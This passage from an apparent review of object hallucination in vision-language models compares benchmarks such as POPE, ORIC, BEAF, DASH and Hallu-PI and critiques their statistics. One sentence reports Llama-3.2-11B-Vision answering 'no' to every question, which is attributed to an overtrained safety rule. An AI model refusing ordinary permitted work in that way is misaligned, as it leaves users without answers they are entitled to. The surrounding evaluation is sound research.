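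That argument goes a little too far. A blank image, like the grey image in the attribute study by Zhang and colleagues, also removes the scene, so the false "yes" could still come from recognising the table. But a photograph rotated by 30 degrees still clearly shows a table, so if rotation changes the answer, the answer probably involved some evidence that is easier to disrupt.

The margin result also has a selection problem. It covers only questions that the model first answered with a false "yes", and those answers can only change to a correct "no". Any disturbance, even a random one, would correct some of them. The total number of hallucinations could still rise. Suppose a model has 200 false positives and 1,300 correct rejections. If an image change corrects 20% of the false positives and spoils 4% of the correct rejections, it removes 40 hallucinations and adds 52.

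Testing whether an image change increases hallucination requires the total false positive rate before and after the change. Wani and colleagues plot how often each type of answer changes but give no table of these totals. They report that rotation and rescaling mainly turned correct "yes" answers into missed objects, while text overlays and crops more often turned correct "no" answers into hallucinations. Their conclusion that image changes make these models more conservative therefore seems to hold for only some changes.

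Some of the errors may not be errors of perception, either. Rotating a photograph can push an object near the corner out of the frame, which makes "no" the right answer even though the benchmark counts it as a miss. The text overlays in the multiple-choice tests read "Answer is A" or similar, and always named an option that the model had not chosen. If the researchers followed the same rule on POPE, every photograph in which the model had correctly rejected an object had "yes" overlaid as the answer. New hallucinations would then come from following the overlay, and would be poor evidence of what happens when visual evidence gets weaker.

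The POPE experiments also leave out blur and noise, which Oh and colleagues mostly used. Wani and colleagues tested these on 100 images from GQA, using only the 2-billion-parameter model. Gaussian blur changed 8.0% of the answers, JPEG compression 7.4%, motion blur 4.3% and Gaussian noise 2.9%. Changes in brightness and contrast affected at most 1.8%. So an average over many corruptions, such as the one for LLaVA above, probably includes some that change almost no answers.

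Their results for noise are hard to reconcile. In another experiment, on 400 examples from the multiple-choice benchmark SEEDBench, random noise changed about half of the model's answers, whether it affected coarse shapes or fine detail. The noise had an amplitude between 1 and 16 on a 255-level scale, and at the lower end a person would see no difference. On another benchmark, noise changed only 3% of answers. Something besides the mere presence of noise must explain the gap, perhaps the strength of the noise or the way the questions are scored. Neither experiment specifically tested questions about absent objects.

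### Larger models were not more stable

Wani and colleagues found on POPE that shifting, rotating or otherwise altering an image changed the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers about as often as the 2-billion-parameter model's, and more often for several kinds of alteration. Rotation had the largest effect, followed by text overlays and rescaling.

The same pattern appeared on MMMU, the test of academic knowledge, where the models also included the LLaVA-OneVision family. The last column of the table gives the share of test items for which at least one image change altered the answer.

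| Model (MMMU) | Accuracy | Answers changed by text overlays | Items with any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 35.9% | 25.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.7% | 38.5% | 61.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 28.5% | 8.6% | 24.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 37.9% | 12.6% | 33.3% |

In both families, the larger model is more accurate but less stable. Gemma-3 also became less stable with size on SEEDBench, where the share of images with at least one changed answer rose from 47.1% for the 4-billion-parameter model to 67.1% for the 12-billion-parameter one. The Gemma results warrant some caution because the paper reports 47% accuracy for the smaller model, but its counts of changed and unchanged answers imply 23%.

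Wani and colleagues interpret this as a sign that larger models have sharper but more fragile decision boundaries. A simpler possible explanation is that some models are stable because they make little use of the image. A model that always picks option A, for example, never changes its answer. This may be the main reason LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B has the lowest rate of change in the table, since its accuracy is not far above chance on four options. The same caveat would apply to the original LLaVA, which almost always answered "yes" on POPE.

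A model can also change its answers often without losing much accuracy, because many changes are corrections. On SEEDBench, shifting the picture turned 694 of Qwen3-VL-2B's 27,944 answers from correct to wrong and 618 from wrong to correct, a net loss of 0.3 percentage points. Rotation lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Text overlays raised it by 1.9 points, mainly because the researchers never used text that named the model's original answer, so an overlay could name the correct option only when the model had been wrong.

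A model's internal state can also change while its answer stays the same. Wani and colleagues compared the last-layer vectors for original and changed images. In Qwen3-VL-2B, a sideways shift moved the vector by 4% of the typical distance between the vectors of unrelated images, rotation by 9% and a text overlay by 78%. They take this as evidence of instability that accuracy doesn't reveal.

This is plausible, but the 78% figure is less alarming than it sounds. The vectors behind it are averaged over the words of a freely worded answer, so the figure will rise even if the model only rewords its answer. In Gemma-3-4B, overlays moved the same kind of vector by only 18% of the distance between unrelated images, yet changed about as many answers as in Qwen3-VL-2B (20% and 19%). How far a vector moves is evidently a poor guide to whether the answer will change, at least when comparing models.

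### Evidence that changed images increase hallucination

Other researchers expect degraded images to increase hallucination, because a model that can't see the picture clearly might report objects that usually appear in that kind of scene. Contrastive decoding, a remedy for hallucination, depends on something like this happening.

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2024) built *Hallu-PI*, a benchmark with 1,260 altered images, to test the effect of changed inputs. They tested 12 models, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision. For nine of the models, they report results under noise, blur, simulated weather and "digital" changes such as pixelation and JPEG compression.

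The evaluation uses CHAIR for descriptions and ACC+ for yes/no questions. ACC+ pairs a question whose answer is "yes" with one whose answer is "no", and gives credit only if the model gets both right. Random guessing scores 25%, and always answering "yes" scores 0%. The original LLaVA scored 6.3% on unaltered images, which fits its tendency to answer "yes" to nearly everything.

The averages below are calculated from the published results for the nine models.

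| Image change | CHAIR (lower is better) | Models whose CHAIR got worse | ACC+ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | n/a | 31.9 |
| Noise | 68.8 | 7 of 9 | 29.7 |
| Blur | 69.7 | 7 of 9 | 30.3 |
| Weather | 67.9 | 6 of 9 | 30.2 |
| Digital | 71.7 | 8 of 9 | 27.0 |

CHAIR, which measures hallucination in descriptions, got worse in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and image change. The average effect was modest, between 0.6 and 4.4 points, and there were clear exceptions. Simulated weather improved GPT-4V's CHAIR from 66.1 to 60.9. Digital changes left its CHAIR almost unchanged at 65.4 but cut its ACC+, which scores yes/no answers, from 47.3 to 34.0.

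A model's CHAIR score can also rise when it invents no more objects but names fewer real ones. Suppose a model names ten objects in a clear photograph, two of which aren't there, for a score of 20%. In a blurred copy, it repeats the same two mistakes but leaves out two of the real objects, so its score rises to 2 out of 8, or 25%. Ding and colleagues report how many of the annotated objects the models mention for some of their other tests, but not alongside these results, so it is hard to know how much of the increase comes from models naming fewer real objects.

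LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR score on unaltered images is also suspiciously high, at 68.9 here compared with 7.4 on AMBER. It is hard to believe that two thirds of the objects the model names in clear photographs are absent. More likely, the annotations list only some of the objects in each image, so real objects outside the list count as hallucinations. Differences of one or two points in this score are therefore weak evidence.

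*Hallu-PI* reports much larger effects for three further changes, but these also change the task. In the first, annotators joined four photographs into a grid and asked about one part of it, such as the top left. The share of LLaVA-1.5's answers with a hallucination rose from 78.3% to 96.3%, and Gemini's from 56.7% to 90.8%. A model that names a dog from the wrong quarter of the grid has made a mistake about location, though the dog is in the image. The second change, cropping, mostly involves pictures of English letters. The third, a misleading prompt, affects the model's prior without changing the visual evidence. It raised the rate from 63.3% to 90.0% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 12.1% to 30.0% for Gemini.

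Ding and colleagues therefore provide some evidence that ordinary image corruptions make descriptions less reliable, and much stronger evidence that models struggle with grids of pictures and leading prompts. In their yes/no tests, models get more question pairs wrong on corrupted images, but ACC+ does not separate hallucinations from missed objects, and the questions also cover number, colour and relations.

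### Does the default answer explain the difference?

One way to reconcile these findings is that models give a default answer when the visual evidence is weak. Blur should then cause more hallucinations in models that default to "yes" and more missed objects in models that default to "no", as the two Qwen models do.

Bayes' rule and signal detection theory lead to the same prediction. The table assumes a balanced test. It repeats the earlier example of a model with prior odds of 4 to 1, whose $d'$ falls from 2 to 1, and adds a second model with prior odds of 1 to 4.

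| Prior odds | Image | $d'$ | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | clear | 2 | 95% | 38% | 79% |
| 4 to 1 | blurred | 1 | 97% | 81% | 58% |
| 1 to 4 | clear | 2 | 62% | 5% | 79% |
| 1 to 4 | blurred | 1 | 19% | 3% | 58% |

The two models have identical accuracy throughout, but blur more than doubles the hallucinations of one and slightly reduces those of the other.

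The best available support for the default-answer explanation comes from the black-image test by Lan and colleagues. Gemma-3-12B was the only model that still answered "yes" when asked about absent objects in a fully black image, and the only one whose false positive rate rose when half the image was black. But the rise was about six answers, and blacking out half an image differs from blurring all of it.

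The evidence for early models is indirect. The original LLaVA answered "yes" for 98% of absent objects in clear photographs, so "yes" was surely its default, although Li and colleagues didn't test it on blank images. Such a model is a poor test of the explanation because its false positive rate can hardly rise. A useful test needs a model that answers mostly correctly on clear images and "yes" on blank ones, and Gemma is the only such model in these studies.

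The default also changed within a single model family. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the successor to the original LLaVA, rejected every absent object on the black images and hallucinated less when half of the image was hidden. The 2.86 points it loses on corrupted POPE photographs may therefore be mostly missed objects, though fog and noise could affect the model differently. Publishing the false positive rates from the existing runs would be enough to check this.

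A default answer of "no" can't explain every result, because a model asked for a description can't reply "no". In the test by Lan and colleagues, hiding half of the image raised CHAIR scores even in models that became more cautious on POPE. The Qwen results from Wani and colleagues and the CHAIR results from Ding and colleagues may both be right, because they come from different models and measure hallucination in tasks that give an uncertain model different options for responding.

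The default can also vary between questions. A model may answer "no" about a fork when the image is blank but lean towards "yes" when the image shows a blurred dinner table, because a table makes a fork more likely. This would probably happen with POPE's adversarial questions, which ask about objects that suit the scene. A test with blank images wouldn't detect it, so a fairer estimate of the default would keep the scene recognisable while hiding the place where the object might be.

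An image change might alter a model's bias but barely affect its sensitivity. This can happen if the change weakens the apparent evidence for present and absent objects by about the same amount and the model's threshold stays the same. In the following invented example, a model answers 3,000 questions, half of them about absent objects.

| | Original images | Blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 93% | 80% |
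| False positive rate | 20% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 86.5% | 86.0% |
| Yes rate | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| $d'$ | 2.32 | 2.25 |
| $c$ | −0.32 | +0.28 |
| Hallucinated objects | 300 | 120 |
| Missed objects | 105 | 300 |

Blur lowers accuracy by only half a point, but the model hallucinates 60% fewer objects and misses nearly three times as many. It still tells present objects from absent ones about as well as before, but it now leans towards "no" instead of "yes". A training method that made the model answer every blurred image exactly as it answers the original would make it perfectly robust to blur, but it would also make the model hallucinate 180 more objects on the blurred images than it does now.

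## What happens when the scene or the domain is unfamiliar?

A sharp photograph can also mislead a model if it shows a familiar object in an odd place, or a familiar place without one of its usual objects. On questions about such mismatches, most models hallucinate more objects and also miss more than they do on POPE, whereas blur and similar image changes made some models more cautious. Pictures from outside MS-COCO can cause even more errors. In a test built from web images, several models that score close to 90% on POPE say that about half of the absent objects are present.

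### A clear image and a misleading prior

In an unusual scene, the link between context and objects that held in training no longer holds, so the model's prior favors the wrong objects. The visual evidence is still as good as in a familiar scene, whereas blur weakens it.

A strong enough prior can outweigh a clear photograph. Suppose an elaborately laid table has no fork but does have a hair drier on it. If the model's prior odds of a fork are 60 to 1 and the clear image gives a likelihood ratio of 1/50, the probability of a fork is still 55%, and the model answers "yes". If the prior odds of a hair drier are 1 to 200, a likelihood ratio of 50 for the hair drier raises its probability to only 20%, and the model answers "no". These figures are invented, but they show why reporting absent objects and missing present ones should both become more common in unfamiliar scenes. The same priors would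 help the model on ordinary photographs, where elaborately laid tables do have forks.

### How ORIC picks its objects

In a preliminary experiment for *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) changed the objects named in 50 POPE questions but kept the photographs and the correct yes-or-no answers. For a baseball field, they replaced a question about a bat with one about a vehicle, which was also present. For a rural scene with a cow, they replaced a question about a truck with one about a sheep, which was also absent. Four models, including GPT-5, answered 96% to 100% of the original questions correctly, but only 56% to 60% of the new ones.

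The researchers then automated the choice of objects. To find objects that are present but unexpected, they rank the labelled objects in a photograph by area and treat the larger half as the background. They give GPT-5 only the names of the background objects and ask it to guess whether each smaller object is also present. If it guesses "no", the object becomes a candidate for a question whose correct answer is "yes".

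For absent objects, the researchers use CLIP, which also supplies LLaVA's encoder, to find the photograph most similar to the original. They score how well each absent object's name fits this second photograph and keep the best matches. For a kitchen, these might be an oven, a microwave and a spoon.

The resulting benchmark has 1,000 questions about present objects and 1,000 about absent ones, all on MS-COCO validation photographs. *ORIC* reports six errors among 300 manually checked questions, either wrong labels or contexts that didn't mislead. It rates 169 of the others as strongly incongruous and 125 as only borderline.

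### More hallucinations and more missed objects

Li, Ling and colleagues tested 18 multimodal language models on ORIC and on POPE, averaging over four wordings of the question. They also tested two open-vocabulary object detectors, which look for any object a user names and draw a box around it. The table gives percentages for some of these models and detectors. The error rates follow from the accuracies and yes rates in the paper, and $d'$ follows from the error rates.

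| Model | Missed objects: POPE → ORIC | False positive rate: POPE → ORIC | $d'$: POPE → ORIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 17 → 29 | 6 → 13 | 2.5 → 1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14 → 25 | 10 → 15 | 2.4 → 1.7 |
| InternVL3-9B | 13 → 28 | 9 → 18 | 2.4 → 1.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 10 → 19 | 13 → 32 | 2.4 → 1.4 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 21 → 43 | 4 → 12 | 2.6 → 1.3 |
| GLM-4v-9B | 29 → 62 | 3 → 8 | 2.4 → 1.1 |
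| OWLv2 (detector) | 10 → 37 | 17 → 19 | 2.2 → 1.2 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (detector) | 9 → 8 | 21 → 45 | 2.2 → 1.5 |

All six language models in the table miss more objects and hallucinate more on ORIC than on POPE. Their sensitivity also falls, so a change in bias alone doesn't explain the errors. GPT-5 hallucinates about twice as many of the absent objects on ORIC as on POPE, but on both tests it misses far more objects than it hallucinates. LLaVA-v1.6-13B hallucinates more objects than it misses on ORIC.

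Five of the 18 models are too weak for this comparison. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, for example, answered "no" to every question on both tests. Li, Ling and colleagues attribute this to an overtrained safety rule about identifying people.

Models miss some of the extra objects because small objects are harder to see. ORIC chooses its present objects from the smaller half of the objects in each photograph, so 45% of them are small, compared with 28% in POPE. But models also miss more objects of the same size on ORIC. Among large objects, Qwen3-VL-8B finds 96% on POPE and 85% on ORIC, and GPT-5 finds 94% and 84%. If POPE had ORIC's mix of sizes, the share of objects found by GPT-5, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-9B would fall by about 3 points. The actual drops are 14 to 18 points, so size explains perhaps a fifth of them. It may explain more, because the size groups are broad and ORIC's objects may also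 be smaller within each group.

A comparison with randomly chosen objects is better for measuring hallucination. Qwen3-VL-8B has a false positive rate of about 3% with random absent objects and 16% with absent objects chosen by CLIP. GPT-5's rate rises from 4% to 16%. These are large increases, but plausible objects are also more likely to resemble something in the picture. A model shown a cow may report a sheep because sheep belong in fields or because the two animals look alike.

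The detectors also do badly on ORIC, although they have no language model to fill in objects that the scene suggests. OWLv2 misses nearly four times as many objects as on POPE, while Grounding DINO hallucinates twice as many. Part of ORIC's difficulty must come from small objects, lookalikes and associations that the detectors have learned. The difference between the two detectors may partly reflect the confidence threshold, since Li, Ling and colleagues counted any detection with at least 0.25 confidence as a "yes".

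### Removing an object and asking again

ORIC changes the question but not the image. Editing the image instead lets researchers ask the same question about both versions, with a different correct answer for each. Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) did this in *BEAF* with the 500 photographs used in POPE. They used an inpainting tool to erase one type of object at a time and fill the gap with invented background, then had people retouch the leftover shadows and fragments. This produced 1,727 edited images.

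They define four measures by comparing answers before and after the edit:

- True understanding is the share of questions about the removed object that the model answers correctly both times, first "yes" and then "no".
- Ignorance is the share it answers wrongly both times.
- Stubbornness is the share for which it gives the same answer both times.
- Indecision is the share of questions about other objects for which its answer changes between correct and wrong.

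The table shows the results as percentages, the first three of which add up to 100%. Random guessing gives a true understanding score of 25%, while always answering "yes" gives 0%. The share of "yes" answers after the object is removed is a false positive rate.

| Model | "Yes" before removal | "Yes" after removal | True understanding | Indecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shikra-7B | 83.9 | 31.6 | 52.7 | 5.7 |
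| InstructBLIP-7B | 84.8 | 51.9 | 33.5 | 5.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 93.9 | 61.4 | 32.6 | 5.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 96.7 | 72.1 | 24.6 | 7.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 96.4 | 72.2 | 24.3 | 6.4 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 95.5 | 84.7 | 11.1 | 6.1 |

After objects were edited out of BEAF's images, LLaVA-v1.5-7B still reported 61% of them. Its false positive rate over all of BEAF's questions about absent objects works out at about 25%, so a general tendency to answer "yes" does not fully explain the 61%. Low indecision suggests that the edits had little effect on answers about the rest of the picture. Shikra did best, and Moon and colleagues suggest this may be because its training included object locations.

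An erased object may leave traces that people overlook. Moon and colleagues used CLIP to score how well the edited region matched the removed object's name, and the average fell only from 53.7 to 47.9. They give no score for regions that never contained the object, so it is hard to tell whether 47.9 reflects a remaining trace. The models are also old, and newer ones still made the same kind of mistake, but less often, when researchers replaced objects in POPE photographs.

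A model's true understanding score is also a weak indicator of how often it hallucinates objects in descriptions. Shikra has by far the highest score, but 77.0% of its descriptions named an absent object, compared with 67.5% for InstructBLIP-7B.

### Replacing an object with an unlikely one

In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace an object instead of erasing it. For each object in a photograph, they pick a companion object that often appears with it, then a replacement that seldom appears with that companion. In one example, a bear stands on skis where one would expect a person. The benchmark contains 757 original MS-COCO photographs, 1,387 edited ones and 9,709 yes/no questions.

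After the edit, the model should still detect the companion, which hasn't changed, so a drop in accuracy on it suggests that the model relied on the missing object. The model should also detect the inserted object. Finally, the researchers ask about absent objects that often accompany the original object. If the original object was causing false reports of them, those reports should become rarer once it is gone.

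Xu and colleagues use "hallucination rate" for the share of inserted objects that the model reports as absent, but these are missed objects. The table converts their accuracies into error rates, in percent. "Familiar objects missed" refers to the companion object in the original photograph.

| Model | Familiar objects missed | Inserted objects missed | False positive rate, original photo | False positive rate, edited photo |
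|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 9.1 | 6.8 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 9.0 | 7.4 | 24.8 | 14.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 11.1 | 29.3 | 27.6 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0 | 27.3 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 | 12.4 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.1 | 21.4 | 12.6 | 12.3 |

InternVL2.5-8B misses inserted objects that don't fit the scene almost three times as often as familiar ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores nearly the same on inserted objects, but it misses just as many familiar ones, so it probably has a general tendency to answer "no", which would also explain why it hallucinates so little. Xu and colleagues cite Qwen2.5-VL as a sign that newer models may depend more on context, but these figures don't support that. Six of the nine models they tested miss inserted objects less often than familiar ones, perhaps because Gemini chose replacements that were easy to paint into the scene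 and therefore easy to see.

Removing the object that usually appears with the absent one reduced false reports by 10 points in Kimi-VL and 7 points in InternVL2.5, but by less than 3 points in the other seven models. For most models, a single neighbouring object apparently explains few of the hallucinations. The rest of the scene remains after the edit and may be enough to suggest the absent object. This fits the error analysis in ORIC, where researchers classified 50 persistent errors from each of three models. They attributed 23 to 25 errors per model to expectations about the whole scene and 14 to 19 to particular objects that usually appear with the absent one.

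### Searching the web for false positives

Benchmarks based on MS-COCO can only show errors that models make on its photographs. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searches ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, for pictures that make a model report an absent object. It covers 380 types of object and three models, PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT.

The search starts with 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it, which a language model writes. For a fire engine, one might be a tall ladder against a building. One version of the method uses these descriptions directly as search queries. The other uses them to start an image generator and then adjusts the generator's input $C$ to minimise

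$$-\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{"Yes"} \mid q(C)) \; - \; \log\big(1 - p_{\text{det}}(\text{object} \mid q(C))\big)$$

Here $q(C)$ is the generated image. The first term is small when the tested model's output indicates that the object is present, and the second is small when an independent object detector does not detect it. The result is a generated image in which the model hallucinates the object.

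The generated pictures are only search queries. For each query, the researchers retrieve 20 real images and keep those in which the model reports the object but the detector's confidence is below 0.1. They then retrieve up to 50 similar images for each one they kept, to check whether the model repeats the mistake. Grouping the images that produce the mistake gives more than 19,000 clusters, containing about 950,000 images in total.

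Some clusters involve obvious associations, such as one in which PaliGemma reported a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in pictures of mountainsides. Others would be hard to guess in advance, such as those in which it reported a leopard in pictures of beads, an apple in pictures of colourful wellington boots and a sausage in pictures of baobab trees. The researchers suspect that the leopard error comes from "leopard beads", which have a spotted pattern.

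The detector makes mistakes too, so people checked 3,800 of the images found for PaliGemma. The object was present in 5.2% of them, and another 7.8% were ambiguous. People also checked PaliGemma's 137 false positives in POPE, where the object was present in 25.5% of cases and another 22.6% were ambiguous. That leaves only 71 clear hallucinations among POPE's 4,500 questions about absent objects, so POPE can barely measure further progress by this model.

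### Rare objects and unknown words

Augustin and colleagues found the most false positives for rare objects, with an average of 506 images per object in the rarest group for PaliGemma. The apparently conflicting finding that models mostly hallucinate objects common in MS-COCO came from free descriptions, in which a model names objects unprompted and is unlikely to mention a ptarmigan. When asked about a ptarmigan, a model that has learned little about what one looks like may answer yes to any image that seems to fit the word.

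An error of this kind is still a hallucination by definition, but it may occur because the model cannot recognize the object, rather than because it strongly associates the object with the scene. Captions that name places such as Ptarmigan Peak or Ptarmigan Ridge could teach a model to connect the word with mountains. Distinguishing the two causes would require testing whether the model can tell a ptarmigan from other birds.

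The wording of the question matters as well. Augustin and colleagues searched for images using the question "Can you see an *object* in this image?" and tried 11 other wordings on the images they found. PaliGemma answered "yes" 72% of the time on average, but only 31% of the time when the wording was close to one from its training. Many of its errors therefore depend on both the question and the picture being unfamiliar.

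On average, the images that fooled one of the three original models also fooled Qwen2-VL about 18% of the time and Llama 3.2 Vision 11% of the time. The researchers built a smaller benchmark, DASH-B, from images that fooled both newer models. It covers 70 types of object, with 1,341 images in which two people agreed that the object was absent and about as many in which it was present.

| Model | POPE accuracy | DASH-B accuracy | DASH-B missed objects | DASH-B false positive rate |
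|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2-2B | 89.4% | 61.7% | 4% | 73% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 88.8% | 68.9% | 3% | 59% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 90.8% | 74.1% | 2% | 50% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 88.7% | 75.1% | 10% | 40% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.6% | 77.5% | 2% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.2% | 86.3% | 4% | 23% |

Nearly all of the errors are hallucinations. These rates show that the failures are systematic and that other models share them. They don't measure how often a model hallucinates in ordinary use, because the researchers searched billions of images for failures and kept the ones that misled several models.

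### Medical and aerial images

In a chest X-ray, the "object" is usually a finding such as fluid around the lungs. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models on 856 chest X-rays with three types of request, producing 15,408 responses. Wang and Li sorted the errors into eight categories and rated their clinical severity. Their automatic error detection agreed well with 250 human annotations (F1 of 0.959).

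The models often reported common findings that were absent and missed rare ones that were present. A model that reads X-rays poorly would make these errors, just as the model in the earlier example hallucinated a fork and missed a hair drier when the image was blurred. In that case, hallucination and failure to recognise unfamiliar content are the same problem. However, a strong prior could also produce this pattern in a model that reads X-rays well. Comparing error rates for each finding with and without the rest of the image would help distinguish between these explanations.

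The most severe hallucinations occurred on normal X-rays. Wang and Li call this paradoxical, but a normal X-ray gives a model more chances to invent a disease, because every disease it names is wrong. The model may also have learned from reports in which doctors mostly describe problems.

Response length alone predicted hallucination well, with an AUC of up to 0.908. In the model with the strongest link, a response with a hallucination was longer than one without in about 91% of random pairs. Combining all six models reduced invented findings by up to 84.8% but increased omissions, much as a stricter threshold would.

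*Med-StepBench* (2026) helps show where such errors begin by testing models on four stages of diagnosis. They must locate the anatomy, identify a lesion, describe its features and reason about the diagnosis. The benchmark contains over a million image-statement pairs based on PET/CT scans of cancer patients, which combine images of anatomy and metabolic activity. If a model fails to locate the right organ, a lesion it reports later probably comes from misreading the scan. Both general and medical models were especially likely to accept clinically plausible but wrong explanations, which resembles the effect of leading questions about ordinary photographs.

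People may not recognise the object in an aerial image either. The people who checked the DASH images found it nearly impossible to tell a barn from a house in a low-resolution aerial view. A model that reports a barn in such an image may be guessing, but nobody can confidently mark the answer wrong. Tests on aerial images therefore need labels from better sources than the image itself, such as maps or sharper photographs.

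### Do the best models on POPE stay ahead?

The answer depends on how different the new test is. The rank correlations below compare model rankings on POPE with those on three of the new tests. For ORIC, they leave out the five models that were too weak to compare. For DASH-B, they leave out the three models the researchers used to find the images, and GPT-4o-mini and Ovis2-8B, whose POPE scores are doubtful.

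| Comparison with POPE | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ORIC, accuracy | 13 | 0.78 |
| ORIC, false positive rate | 13 | 0.90 |
| DASH-B, accuracy | 13 | 0.47 |
| Causal-HalBench, accuracy | 7 | about 0 |

Models rank in much the same order on ORIC as on POPE, particularly for hallucination. GLM-4v-9B, Kimi-VL and GPT-5 have the three lowest false positive rates on both tests, and Molmo-7B and EVE-7B have the two highest. A model's tendency to answer "yes" or "no" seems to carry over when the objects become harder. However, the five most accurate models on POPE are within one point of each other on that test but more than seven points apart on ORIC.

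The order of the models shows no consistent trend between POPE and Causal-HalBench, although Xu and colleagues see one. InternVL2.5-8B ranks first of seven models on POPE, with 88.7%, and last on Causal-HalBench, with 78.8%. Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, especially since their POPE scores span less than three points. The 13 models in the DASH-B comparison are also within about three points of each other on POPE, so a small measurement error could change their order.

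Hallucination rates show a clearer reversal because the differences are much larger. PaliGemma2-3B hallucinated less than InternVL2.5-26B on POPE (2.7% against 14.4%) but more on DASH-B (59% against 43%). The search may have put PaliGemma2-3B at a disadvantage, since many of the images come from attempts to fool its predecessor. Even so, someone who chose PaliGemma2-3B for its low hallucination rate on MS-COCO photographs could not count on that advantage with pictures from the web.

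## Does training with an information bottleneck carry robustness over to hallucination tests?

Oh and colleagues designed Vittle (Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning) to make multimodal language models more robust to changes in their input. It adds a small layer inside the language model and penalises the model for carrying more information about the input than it needs to answer. Vittle improved accuracy on corrupted POPE photographs in all three models trained with it. But it also improved accuracy on the original photographs, and in the main 7-billion-parameter model the gap between the two hardly changed. Vittle reduced the drop in performance under shift much more for open-ended answers.

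### The information bottleneck

A model can learn to rely on features of its training photographs that have nothing to do with the question, such as the lighting, and its answers may then change when those features do. The information bottleneck principle tries to prevent this by rewarding internal vectors that help predict the answer and penalising whatever else they record about the input. Vittle aims to maximise

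$$I(Z,Y) - \beta\, I(Z,X)$$

Here $X$ is the image and question, $Y$ is the desired answer, and $Z$ is the set of the model's internal vectors. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes information about the input in $Z$.

Suppose half of a set of photographs of laid tables show a fork and, independently, half are foggy, but the photographs are otherwise identical. The model has to say whether there is a fork. Vectors that record both facts contain two bits of information about the input but only one about the answer, so they score $1 - 2\beta$. Vectors that record only the fork score $1 - \beta$, and vectors that record nothing score 0. If $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, recording only the fork scores highest. If $\beta$ is above 1, recording nothing scores highest, and the model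 can only guess.

Oh and colleagues don't train on corrupted photographs, so the model never learns directly that fog is irrelevant. The bottleneck penalty acts on the variation in ordinary training images, and only testing can show whether this helps with fog.

The objective also treats every training answer as correct. If GPT-4 mentioned a fork when describing a table that has none, vectors that record "a laid table" help predict the word "fork", so the objective rewards the model for keeping that information. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the training answers.

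### Turning the principle into a training method

Nobody can calculate these two amounts of information exactly for a large model. Vittle therefore maximises a lower bound that it can estimate from training examples:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(Y\mid Z)\big] - \beta\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Z_v\mid X_v)\,\|\,r(Z_v)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Z_t\mid X_v,X_t)\,\|\,r(Z_t)\big)\Big)$$

The first term is the average log-probability of the desired answer, which ordinary training also maximises. The two divergences stand in for $I(Z,X)$, one for the image tokens ($v$) and one for the text tokens ($t$). Image tokens come first in the sequence and each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the image vectors depend on the image alone, while the text vectors depend on both the image and the text.

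For each token, Vittle computes a bell-shaped distribution of possible vectors, $p$, and the divergence measures how far $p$ is from a reference distribution, $r$. If a token's distribution always equals the reference, whatever the image shows, the token carries no information about the image and the divergence is zero. The researchers call the reference a "prior", but it is unrelated to the prior odds that an object is present.

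Vittle comes in two versions. In Vittle (F), the reference is fixed, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. The cost of a dimension with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

For example, a dimension with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 adds about 2.3 to the penalty. Vittle (L) learns the mean and variance of the reference distribution during training and uses the same values for every example. This gives it more freedom to keep patterns typical of the training data.

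With the bottleneck in place, the 7-billion-parameter model processes an image and a question as follows:

1. The first 24 of its 32 blocks work as usual and produce a vector $z$ for each token.
2. Two small networks, one for image tokens and one for text tokens, turn each vector into a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$.
3. The model draws a random vector from this distribution, $\tilde{z} = \mu + \sigma \odot \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise.
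4. It mixes this sample with the original vector, $\hat{z} = (1-\alpha)z + \alpha\tilde{z}$.
5. The last eight blocks use the mixed vectors to produce the answer.

Writing the sample as a mean plus scaled noise lets the training algorithm adjust $\mu$ and $\sigma$ in the usual way. The mixing weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.5 during training and stays at 0.5 when the model is used. Training failed to converge when the researchers raised the weight to 0.75 or 1, or when they placed the layer too early in the model.

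Because of the mixing, half of the original vector $z$ bypasses the bottleneck. The penalty limits only the information in $\tilde{z}$, so Vittle restricts information less strictly than its objective suggests. Some of its benefit might come from the added noise, which could train the later blocks to handle small changes in the vectors. A version with the noise and no penalty would test this, but the weakest penalty that Oh and colleagues tried was a tenth of their default.

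The extra layer adds about 1.5% to the number of trainable parameters. Training took about 13.4 hours, compared with 11.1 for the ordinary method, but answering a question took only about 2% longer.

### EMID, a measure of robustness based on information

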